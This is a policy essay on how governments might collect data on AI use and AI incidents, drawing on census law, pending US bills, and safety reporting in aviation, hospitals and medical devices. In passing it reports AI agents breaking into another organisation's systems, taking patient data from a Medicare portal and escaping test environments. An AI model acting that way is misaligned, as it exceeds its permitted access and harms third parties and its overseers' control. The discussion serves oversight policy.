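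The justices accepted that an accurate census depends largely on public cooperation, and that Congress had promised confidentiality to encourage it. But their ruling also kept Denver from getting the addresses it needed to check a count that affected its federal funding. The city wanted them only for that purpose, and the trial judge had ordered officials to remove names and swear city staff to secrecy. Outside researchers would have the same difficulty if an AI usage total looked wrong.

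### AI surveys, bills and agreements

The Census Bureau already measures AI use this way. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million employers in panels of roughly 200,000, and since 2023 it has regularly asked whether they use AI. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* reports that 18% of firms said they did in February 2026, and by December Fortune was reporting a Census figure of about a quarter. The bureau withheld about 28% of the survey's state-level figures to protect respondents' confidentiality.

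Those answers come from firms that use AI, but developers have richer data because they can see what tasks people give their models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) proposed that the Labor Department obtain anonymised usage statistics from developers and link them to employment, earnings and hiring in each occupation. Researchers could then test, for instance, whether hiring slows in the occupations that use AI most.

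Several bills would expand federal data collection on AI and work. Senators Mark Kelly, Jim Banks and Todd Young introduced the AI DATA Act (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act*), which would add questions about AI and its effects on hiring to the Census survey and require quarterly results. The AWARE Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act*, 2026) would direct the Bureau of Labor Statistics to report on AI use at work. A House committee approved it 19 to 14 in June, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*, and the bureau would have 18 months from enactment to start collecting data.

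The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, which Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced in April, would let developers voluntarily send the Labor Department aggregate data showing what share of AI use goes to tasks such as writing and coding, broken down by region and age group. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, which makes them less useful to rivals. PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* describes another bill that would set up voluntary data-sharing by private companies, with confidentiality protections and a public roster. Like the FRONTIER Act, all four bills will lapse in January unless they pass.

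The Labor Department has arranged to get data on AI and jobs from technology companies without a new law. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* quotes the acting secretary, Keith Sonderling, as saying the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many of them. He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data, and said the findings would be public.

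These efforts offer companies very different protection.

| Programme | Use limited to statistics | Exempt from records requests | Criminal penalty for staff who leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census business survey, including the AI DATA Act's questions | Yes, under Title 13 | Yes | Yes |
| AWARE Act | Yes, if the bureau collects the data under a CIPSEA pledge | Probably, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
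| Workforce Transparency Act | No clause | Yes | No clause |
| Labor Department agreements | No terms reported | No terms reported | No terms reported |

The AI DATA Act has no confidentiality clause, but the Census questions don't need one because Title 13 already applies to them. The Labor Department's agreements are harder to assess. A memorandum cannot make disclosure a crime or exempt data from the Freedom of Information Act, so a company's protection depends on existing law, above all on whether the department collected the data under a CIPSEA pledge.

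The Workforce Transparency Act, a U.S. Senate bill, differs from the statistical-agency model more than its language about aggregation and privacy suggests. A statistical agency normally collects data from named companies and aggregates it itself. Under the bill, each developer would aggregate its own data before sending it, so officials could not check whether two developers meant the same thing by "coding". The bill also excludes any information that a developer has "contractually defined as confidential", so a developer could narrow its report by rewriting its customer contracts. If a company knowingly misrepresented its data, the department could ask a court for an order against it, but the bill provides no fine.

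The Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 would bar federal agencies from drawing an adverse inference against a company that declined to take part, but no clause stops an agency from using a participant's own figures against it. A summary from Sen. Warner's office, *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), describes the ban as covering inferences from a company's "participation", which is broader than the bill's wording. A CIPSEA pledge could protect participants' figures, but the bill does not require one.

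### The argument and its weak points

The argument for using reports only for statistics has four premises: companies hold back because they fear their answers will be used against them; a legal limit on use removes that fear; companies then answer more fully and accurately; and the public gains more from better totals than it loses by giving up information about individual companies.

Some of the best evidence that companies report less honestly when they fear investigation comes from the investigators themselves. According to Goldfield, the FTC preferred a census form to its own because it expected companies to answer the census form more honestly. Scammon wrote in 1961, while the St. Regis case was pending, that reports were missing from some of the largest companies and that firms had grown more reluctant to supply data voluntarily. The worry is much older than antitrust law. George Washington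 suspected that some people had understated their numbers in the first census because they feared a tax. But Goldfield was recalling the FTC's beliefs some thirty years later, nobody seems to have checked the forms against the companies' books, and Scammon was defending his own agency.

Companies also give inaccurate answers for reasons other than fear. Goldschlag points out that workers may use AI inside other software without knowing it, and a confidentiality pledge won't help them report it. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used "in the production of goods and services" to AI used "in any business function", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17%, although the confidentiality guarantee stayed the same. If a developer were asked how many people use its system "for work", it would have just as much room to choose an answer.

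Whether a use restriction removes developers' fear of reporting depends on what else the government can do. When California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI, what the company has told a statistician makes little difference. The restriction can ensure only that the report itself won't make matters worse. That may be enough for a developer that already keeps detailed usage logs. It helps less if the developer would have to investigate something new to answer, because the investigation would create internal documents that a court could demand.

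The developer must also believe the promise of confidentiality. Officials have broken such promises in wartime, and in 1991 the Justice Department decided that the government's energy statisticians had to hand over company data for law enforcement. CIPSEA later gave statistical agencies a stronger legal basis for refusing. Anderson and Seltzer still doubt that the agencies could withstand a sustained attack from someone as powerful as an attorney general.

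Even a company with nothing to fear may not bother to answer well. The Census survey has some of the strongest confidentiality protection in American law, yet only about 10 to 15% of the firms in each panel respond. Axios also reports plummeting response rates at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, though CIPSEA has not become weaker. Congress wrote in CIPSEA that declining trust harms the accuracy and completeness of statistics, which may explain these rates, but busy staff and long forms could explain them too. Experiments that vary the pledge and keep the questions the same are better evidence of its effect, because the trend cannot show what would have happened without a pledge.

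A legal duty helps with missing answers but does less about careless or false ones, which someone has to detect. A statistical agency can look for them because it sees named data. It can compare a company's answer with last year's or with a competitor's, and call to ask about the difference. CIPSEA lets the three main agencies compare their records to make this kind of correction. A scheme that accepts only totals from developers loses this check but keeps most of the secrecy.

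Celler objected to the last premise, that totals are worth the secrecy. He argued that the public has a right to know what its government knows, and that keeping companies' returns secret could shelter the firms that antitrust law was supposed to catch. The same could happen with AI. Under CIPSEA, an official who saw from a usage report that one developer's customers were mostly committing fraud could not give the developer's name to the police without the developer's consent.

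Supporters can reply that without the pledge the official would never have seen the figure. That is a fair answer if the developer would otherwise have said nothing and no regulator could have compelled the same information. The totals also have to be good enough to justify the trade. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, finds that existing federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the US labour market. Surveys of firms often use yes-or-no questions, and researchers cannot connect the answers to what happened to the firms' workers. More honest answers would not fix either problem.

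### Why usage fits better than incidents

Using reports only for statistics suits information that is useful mainly as a total. A labour economist who wants to know how much coding people now do with AI needs the combined figure and has little use for each developer's share. A delay of 91 days does little harm to a study of trends over two years. If a company's users start translating more documents, nobody has to intervene at that company. The main difficulty with usage data is that a total drawn from very few developers can reveal one developer's figure to the others.

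Statistics-only reporting suits capabilities less well than incidents. A government worried about biological weapons cares far more about the most capable model than the average one. An average score would hide how capable that model is, and publishing the highest score would often identify its developer. A statistical agency could still publish how many models passed a given test, but officials who needed to inspect one of them would have to learn which one it was from another source.

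For incidents, the restriction can do serious harm. Suppose OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach in August to an American statistical agency, under a CIPSEA pledge. If OpenAI withheld consent, a statistician who wilfully warned the Australian government would have risked five years in prison. The agency could have published months later that developers had reported one breach of a public health system that quarter. Australia could not have used that figure to repair its portal or to find out whose data the agent took and tell the patients.

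The United States counts workplace injuries through a confidential statistical survey, but employers must separately report the most serious cases to a safety regulator. A similar count of AI incidents could show whether break-ins were becoming more common, if developers defined them the same way. But to prevent the same accident, engineers at another company would need to know how the agent got out, which safeguard failed and what the staff missed. A statistical agency would have to remove much of that detail before publishing because it could identify the developer.

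## The case for protected safety reports, and the record in aviation and hospitals

Supporters of protected safety reporting want engineers at other companies to see how a failure happened, with only the reporter's identity removed. Their model is American aviation, whose present reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misread an ambiguous procedure on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots and notified the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (Finlayson and Ims, 1983, *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*). But no mechanism existed for sharing the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

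The TWA crew needed to know which instruction had misled the United crew and why. A national count of near misses would not have shown this, and only the United crew could explain it. People in that position have often broken a rule, and if they keep quiet, nobody may ever find out. Supporters therefore want to offer them secrecy and relief from penalty. Secrecy keeps their names from the regulator, their employer and the press. Relief from penalty protects them if the regulator learns of the same event another way, for instance from radar.

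### How the aviation system works

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration funds it and waives some penalties for those who use it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can all report voluntarily.

Suppose a pilot descends below the altitude a controller gave her, notices, and climbs back. She reports it to NASA on a form with her name on a tear-off strip. A lawyer with aviation experience reads the report first. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department with her name attached, and if it describes an accident, to the National Transportation Safety Board. Those reports are not kept confidential and do not protect her from penalties. NASA does not screen for breaches of ordinary aviation rules, which are what most pilots would worry about. An analyst may phone her with questions,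 then deletes the names of people, companies and aircraft and mails the date-stamped strip back to her, after which even NASA cannot identify her.

By regulation, the FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to punish her. That is a use restriction, and it does not stop the FAA from acting on a radar record of the same descent. For that she needs the safe harbour. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, sets out its terms as they stood in the 1990s, when he directed the system for NASA. The FAA could still find that she broke a rule, but it would neither fine her nor suspend her licence if:

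- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found her in violation of any rule in the previous five years;
- she could prove that she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation.

Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy* explains that the finding counts against her for five years, so in practice she can use the relief only once in that time. The FAA later reworded the last condition so that the ten days can also start when she became aware of the violation, or should have.

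*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes a hazard that reports to the system helped correct. On a dark night, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave him a heading over ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The pilot asked about the terrain at least three times before he got an answer. A single report might have looked like an isolated incident, but his was the second of its kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

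### Why the regulator gave the system to NASA

After the TWA crash, the FAA first tried to collect the reports itself. Its Aviation Safety Reporting Program opened in spring 1975 and offered to waive penalties. It received no reports in its first six months, according to a 2018 account by AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

Pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the FAA, whatever it promised, because it could take away their licences. Eisenbraun writes that aviation groups had also helped the FAA with an earlier study of near collisions and believed it had manipulated or omitted the data. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else would have to receive the reports. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect them, since NASA was a research agency with no power to punish anyone.

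The FAA also won the industry's support by removing airlines' names and the make and model of aircraft from the database. This protected companies as well as pilots, but it meant that someone who found a cluster of similar reports could not tell from the database whether they all came from one airline or one type of aircraft.

### What happened when the protection changed

The FAA had already tried offering immunity because it believed that many near collisions went unreported for fear of enforcement. From January 1968, it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report revealed a violation. It would also keep a report from the public if the reporter asked in writing, under terms that FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) repeats. After the first year, FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968) called the reporting "successful"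 but gave no count. The immunity ended on 31 December 1971, although FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) still encouraged pilots to report.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. In 1979, witnesses who wanted to keep a later immunity rule told Congress that the FAA had revoked the earlier one after about a year, and that reports then fell so far that the agency abandoned the programme. Eisenbraun repeats this, but the FAA's circulars show that the immunity lasted four years. Finlayson and Ims write that pilots were generally apathetic even while they had immunity, because they did not trust it. Reports may well have fallen after 1971, but without yearly counts nobody can say by how much, or whether the remaining reports were less honest.

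The move to NASA in 1976 is a better comparison because the recipient of the reports changed while the waiver of penalties stayed almost the same. Reports rose about tenfold, according to the 1979 testimony, and Billings records 1,464 in NASA's first quarter. The tenfold figure is not fully consistent with AOPA's claim that the FAA had received no reports at first, but both accounts indicate that few pilots reported to the FAA, despite its promise not to punish them. Industry groups had also begun urging their members to take part, so trust in NASA may not explain the whole increase.

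Three years later the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the waiver and keep only the secrecy. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and lost another 116 to the waiver. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond said, "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." A congressman who studied the cases blamed more than a quarter of the losses on the FAA, which had missed its own deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed.

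Pilots' groups predicted that reporting would collapse, and the two sides compromised. Before July 1979, a report protected everyone involved in the incident. Afterwards, it protected only the person who filed it, and only if they had a clean record.

Reporting fell by at most about a quarter after the waiver was narrowed. NASA had received 16,000 reports in just under three years by March 1979, or about 5,500 a year. Finlayson and Ims put the total at more than 32,000 in a study they finished in January 1983. The rate after March 1979 was therefore at least 4,200 a year if that count dates from late 1982, or 5,200 if it dates from early 1982. These totals may understate the drop, because two pilots in one cockpit now each had a reason to file. Reynard concluded that a system might manage without waiving penalties, but that limits on how the regulator uses the reports are essential. He had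 an interest in the system's reputation, but these figures support his conclusion.

NASA has collected more than 1.4 million aviation safety reports and has never revealed a reporter's identity. That record probably reassures a nervous pilot more than the wording of any statute, but a new AI agency would not have one.

### Whether pilots became more honest

More than 70% of the reports NASA had received by the mid-1990s described human errors, and Reynard found that most reporters were frank about their own. A NASA official told Congress in 1979 that people often described mistakes they would not tell anyone else about. This is decent evidence of candour among those who report. But Bond said that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error, and reporting someone else's mistake takes less courage. NASA's analysts are not allowed to check an account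 with other witnesses, so they cannot tell how many reporters left out the worst part.

When the FAA investigated a possible violation in the 1970s, it asked NASA whether anyone had reported the incident. NASA's managers examined a sample of these enquiries from 1978 and found reports for 175 of about 3,300. The system's defenders cited this to show that the waiver rarely got in the way of enforcement. But it also means that about 95% of these suspected violations, which the FAA had learned of by other means, went unreported to NASA at a time when a single report could have protected everyone involved. That is a low reporting rate for the world's best-known protected reporting system, even though some pilots may not have known they had broken a rule and the waiver did not cover every case.

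By contrast, FAA systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, according to an estimate cited by Wei and Heim. The two figures come from different decades and different systems, but pilots usually have no reason to hide a bird strike.

NASA later interviewed 25,000 pilots after promising them anonymity, according to a SmarterTravel article that retells an Associated Press story. The pilots described near collisions far more often than the FAA's voluntary reports had suggested. Two crews can describe the same near collision, which would inflate the survey's count, but the result suggests that some pilots will tell an interviewer about events they never reported on their own.

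Counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to honesty. In the year to September 2012, recorded cases of American aircraft flying too close together rose from 1,895 to 4,394. Bellamy (2013) reports that the FAA attributed the rise to better reporting, because a new system had begun to record such events automatically. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* adds that staff could now also report without fear of punishment, and that congressional auditors doubted that changes in reporting explained the entire increase.

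Organizations that receive safety reports can be less than candid too. After President Reagan fired most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, recounts how a consumer group obtained the raw field reports under the Freedom of Information Act and found many that had never reached the FAA's database. The FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

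### Hospitals

A hospital is in some ways a closer match for an AI company than a pilot is, because it is an organisation with managers, lawyers and insurers. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send accounts of errors to outside bodies called patient safety organisations, which analyse them and advise on prevention. Those accounts are legally privileged, so patients who sue cannot obtain them, though they can still obtain their medical records. The Act also bars a hospital from punishing an employee for reporting in good faith, but it gives no protection from liability or punishment for the error itself.

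Some hospitals have claimed the privilege for records it doesn't cover. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident records that state law required it to keep. An AI developer might similarly try to withhold a report it owes the public by sending it to a protected body first.

Denmark's patient safety law, in force since 2004, requires hospital staff to report adverse events and bars their employers, the health authorities and the courts from punishing them for what they report. Investigations that start from a patient's complaint can still go ahead. Denmark later extended the system to care outside hospitals and let patients and relatives report as well, so growth in the number of reports reflects wider coverage as well as any gain in candour.

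Medicine also has an independent record of what happened in patients' charts. Researchers can list the harm they find there and check how much of it staff reported. Classen and colleagues (2011), in *Health Affairs*, did this for 795 patients at three American hospitals. Several methods together found 393 adverse events, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had caught four of them. Sari and colleagues (2007), in the *British Medical Journal*, found 324 safety incidents at an English hospital. Staff had reported 54 of them, or 17%, including 21 that the chart review missed.

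In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department examined why hospital staff leave harmful events unreported. Hospital reporting systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients in the month studied. In 62% of the events, staff had not thought of the event as reportable. In the other 25% or so, they usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. Fear may explain some of the last group, but it doesn't explain the 62%, and a promise of confidentiality does little to get a report from a nurse who thinks there is nothing to report. AI developers may have the same problem with near misses, since an engineer who stops a misbehaving agent may regard the incident as an ordinary bug.

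None of these studies compared protected staff with unprotected staff. The American patients were also treated before January 2009, when the rules implementing the 2005 Act took effect. The studies show that voluntary reports can miss most of the harm, but not how much of the missed harm staff would report if they had legal protection.

### What supporters propose for AI

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports from developers. It would also require developers to report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use, and to preserve specified data. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. United's warning reached the FAA in 1974, and GovAI notes that OpenAI similarly notified European authorities of the Hugging Face break-in. But EU rules, it says, do not require developers to share the lessons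 routinely across the industry.

The new duties would create penalties that a safe harbour could waive. A pilot who strays from her altitude has probably broken a rule, so the FAA can waive a penalty. An AI developer's near miss often breaks no AI law, and California's fines for failing to report a more serious incident are small. Developers have more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers, which a regulator cannot waive.

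A safe harbour with aviation's exclusions would not have covered the best-known AI incidents of 2026. A break-in at another company has a victim and may be a crime, so under NASA's rules the report would go to prosecutors with the developer's name attached. The safe harbour would cover a report of an agent that escaped its test environment if staff stopped it before it reached anyone else.

"Inadvertent" would also need a new definition. A company could say that almost everything its AI agents do is inadvertent, because no employee chose it. A rule for AI would have to be based on earlier human decisions, such as whether a manager switched off a monitor or ignored an agent's previous escape.

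Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, companies instead share information with one another. The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the information for purposes that include safety research, testing models and planning for incidents, and the Forum has built legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. A similar agreement among airlines could have solved United's problem if TWA had been a member. The Forum says it wants to add more companies and explore sharing with governments.

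Aviation partly supports the Forum's warning that sharing should not trigger a duty to report, because the FAA agreed not to search NASA's files for violations. But a report to NASA has never excused anyone from filing a report that another rule requires. The Forum, whose members would have the new duty to report, also disagrees with GovAI by arguing that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory ones.

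European aviation law combines mandatory reporting with protection for the people who report. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report listed occurrences, including many near misses, within 72 hours. Their organisation then has 72 hours to notify the authorities. If it finds a safety risk, it must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. Authorities keep personal names out of the national database and may not use the reports to assign blame. Governments generally may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only from a report, and employers may not penalise staff for one. The protection does not apply if someone acted wilfully or showed serious disregard for an obvious risk.

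A version of the regulation for AI could require developers to report every escape from a test environment and protect the employees who document it. The existing regulation shows that a legislature can write such a rule, but any rise in European reports since 2015 would be open to the same doubts as the American counts.

### Pilots, nurses and companies

Critics doubt that the protections given to pilots and nurses who report mistakes would change what a frontier developer reports. Pilots and nurses are individuals who can lose a career over one mistake, while a developer is a company with investors, rivals and a legal department.

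Finlayson and Ims faced this problem when they studied whether nuclear power could copy the NASA system. The FAA usually punished individual pilots rather than airlines, whereas the nuclear regulator usually punished utilities rather than their operators. The country also had only 75 working plants, so it would be harder to hide a reporter's identity. They still recommended a similar system, with changes to suit the industry. Like nuclear law, SB 53 penalizes the company, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than there were nuclear plants.

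Companies can also exploit a safe harbour more systematically than individuals can. The airline that handed out blank forms was already doing so by 1979, and an AI company's lawyers could file a vague protective report on every anomaly. Pilots have a further reason to be honest because, as Reynard notes, accidents usually endanger them too, whereas an engineer whose agent breaks into a stranger's server is in no physical danger.

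Supporters can reply that a company reports only what its staff pass on. An engineer who notices something odd in a log decides whether to write it up, a manager decides whether to send it on, and a lawyer decides how to word it, all with their careers at risk. Aviation has built reporting channels for people in this position. Wei and Heim report that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, and NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes the limited immunity the FAA gives pilots who report to their own airline.

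This is a good reply, but it supports protecting employees much more than forgiving companies. A pilot mainly fears the FAA, and the FAA can promise not to punish her. An AI engineer may fear an employer more, so the law would have to forbid retaliation, as the European regulation and the American hospital act do. Employees could then report to an independent body that removed their names. The developer would still have its own duty to report and would still be liable for failing to.

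A developer that disliked this arrangement could let fewer people see its incident logs. Fewer employees would then have anything to report, but fewer would also be able to spot and fix the developer's failures.

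## The case for public disclosure

Advocates of public disclosure object that both statistics-only reporting and protected reporting leave the people at risk waiting for an official to act. They want developers' reports published with the developers named. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which tracks what 13 organisations publish, argues that public transparency matters more as developers share more information in private.

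*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request before California passed SB 53, made a similar argument. It summed up its principles for state AI policy as "trust but verify", and called for companies to publish more about their safety practices and testing and for outsiders to verify what they published. SB 53 required developers to publish some of this information, but it exempted incident reports from public records requests.

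### A right to know and a claim about accuracy

One argument for public disclosure is that people have a right to know about the dangers a company exposes them to. The company has rarely asked their permission, and it often knows about a danger when they do not. They can take precautions, object or sue only if they know too. The company therefore owes them the information, even if telling them makes nothing safer. Any patients whose data OpenAI's agent took from the Medicare portal had a right to be told, whatever the Australian government would have done with an earlier warning.

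American law already recognises a similar right to information about pollution. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. Two years later Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires factories to report their releases of listed chemicals every year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory, where residents can look up a local factory without giving a reason.

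Advocates also claim that companies report more accurately when outsiders can read the reports. A customer, a former employee or a rival may know enough to spot a false statement, and a company that expects such readers should be more careful. Outsiders can also see whether the regulator acts on the reports.

The public can have a right to information whether or not publishing it makes it more accurate. Residents might have a right to a factory's figures even if publication did nothing to improve them. Nobody has a right to know how well a chatbot does on a mathematics test, but publishing the score lets other people check it by rerunning the test. If publicity makes companies record less, the right to know conflicts with the aim of accurate reporting, because the public would have a right to reports with little in them. Advocates of disclosure reply that a right should not depend on the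 company's goodwill, so the law should require reports and punish false ones, though this works only if someone can detect which reports are false.

### The injury reports that surgeons could not see

Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about injuries and malfunctions. Most reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and engineers search for signs of safety problems. In about 2000 the FDA began to let makers of certain devices send it periodic spreadsheets instead, which only the agency could see. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* traces the programme to a staff shortage. About 15 people were reading thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical.

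The exemption eventually covered about 100 devices, including surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski had searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

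Robert Califf, a deputy commissioner and then commissioner of the FDA between 2015 and 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme. An agency spokeswoman defended it as a more efficient way to review reports, with no loss in the quality of the review or the information. Researchers asked for the data, but Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said he had no immediate plans to release them (KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*). The FDA published them in June 2019.

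The release covered 5.7 million incidents over two decades. They included 176 deaths, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*, although companies were supposed to report deaths publicly unless they involved certain heart valves. Of the 59 deaths that did not qualify for the exception, only eight appeared to have led to a revised report. The FDA replied that these deaths made up 0.001% of the reports and that it had revoked some exemptions when companies kept filing ineligible events. The agency began reviewing stapler safety soon after the first news story and later put staplers under stricter oversight.

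The FDA's handling of surgical stapler failures is strong evidence that a regulator can fail without the public noticing. The agency had held reports of the failures for more than 15 years, and one of its officials had published an article about them in 2004, but it tightened its rules only after journalists exposed the confidential reporting programme. The secrecy harmed patients, as well as surgeons choosing a stapler. A former manager at a device company said that sales representatives could print out only the public reports and not mention the rest.

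The case provides much less evidence about candour. Manufacturers sent far more stapler reports to the hidden database than to the public one because they were following the exemption's instructions, so the difference does not show that secrecy made them more forthcoming. Publicity did not stop them from reporting, either. Medtronic, which owns a leading stapler maker, publicly reported 1,000 malfunctions or injuries involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after it lost the exemption. But without an independent count of failures, nobody can tell which system captured the larger share.

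Public reports can also mislead. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, a study of public reports on a contraceptive implant, warns that such reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or biased, and that the FDA removes trade secrets from them. Researchers also cannot use the reports to calculate a failure rate, because they do not know how many people use the device. The FDA's replacement for the hidden programme lets a company describe many similar malfunctions in one public report, so a reader who counts reports could mistake 156 incidents for one. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, notes that the details of reported harm from medical devices that use AI are often not public, which gives other health systems less chance to learn from it.

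### Publicity after a workplace inspection

Publishing a company's failures can change how other companies behave. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, began to issue press releases about employers with large fines, and its regional offices generally did so when a fine passed a cut-off of around $40,000. Employers fined just under and just over the cut-off had usually committed similar violations, but only those over it got a press release.

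Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cut-off as a natural experiment. At other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of an employer that had received a press release, inspectors later found 73% fewer violations than near one that had not. Injuries fell as well. Johnson calculated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

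This is good evidence that publicity deters bad conduct. But government inspectors found these violations, so the employer could not keep them out of the press release by staying quiet. When the information comes from the company's own report, fear of publicity gives it a reason to conceal violations as well as to prevent them. Which reason is stronger probably depends on how likely the company is to be caught. Hiding an incident is risky after an agent breaks into another company, because the victim may publish first, as Hugging Face did. But if staff catch an agent inside the developer's own network, outsiders may never find out.

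### Toxic releases and the air monitors

The Toxics Release Inventory is a better test of whether publication makes self-reports accurate, because the factories supply the figures. The law lets them estimate their releases and does not require them to install new monitors. After publication began, factories reported large drops in emissions, which many people took as proof that the right-to-know law was working.

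De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the falls in air emissions that factories reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. The air did not always improve as much as the reports implied. They also examined the first digits of the factories' figures. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Guessed or invented numbers often do not follow it, and neither did the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals.

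Neither test proves that a particular factory lied. Monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, and rounding an honest estimate can change the pattern of digits. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that publication alone makes reports accurate. Factories had been reporting publicly under their own names for almost two decades, yet some of the improvement they reported seems not to have happened.

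The study also supports part of the advocates' case. Two academics could test the reports because the EPA had published them and had separately measured the air with monitors. If the figures had been secret, they might have been just as wrong, and nobody outside the agency could have found out. AI has few equivalents of an air monitor, and developers own most of the logs that could serve as one.

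### Report cards for heart surgeons

Critics of public disclosure warn that companies will try to improve the published figure and neglect what it is supposed to measure. Their best-known evidence comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A surgeon who worried that the adjustment was too small could protect their published rate by turning away the sickest patients.

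*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with those elsewhere, before and after publication, using records from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients. Patients and hospitals also became better matched, which was one of the aims. But on balance, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. The study concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

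Doctors could also alter the records. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease more than doubled in about two years. Making patients look sicker on paper improved a surgeon's adjusted death rate. They estimated that changes in recording explained about two-fifths of the fall in the state's adjusted death rate. Some of the new diagnoses may have been correct ones that doctors had not previously recorded, in which case publication also made the records more complete.

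Defenders of the report cards point to Peterson and colleagues (1998), in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*. Among elderly New Yorkers who had a bypass, deaths within 30 days fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. The study found no sign that surgeons were sending more patients out of state, and New Yorkers became more likely to get a bypass after a heart attack. But deaths among people who have surgery can fall because surgeons refuse the riskiest cases. Dranove and colleagues followed heart attack patients whether or not they had an operation, so their study is the better test of whether selecting patients caused harm. It does not show that every published measure does harm. Better risk adjustment or an audit of the records would have made the report cards harder to manipulate.

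An AI developer has more control over its published figures than a surgeon does. It chooses which dangerous capabilities to test for and how hard to push the model, so it can truthfully report a reassuring result from a weak test. Ranking developers by their reported incidents would be worse, because a developer could improve its position by monitoring its agents less.

### What AI developers publish

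Two indexes track what AI companies disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average fell to about 41, from 58 in 2024, which put it close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. (Bommasani helps lead this index as well as being a lead writer of the California report, so the two are not independent voices.)

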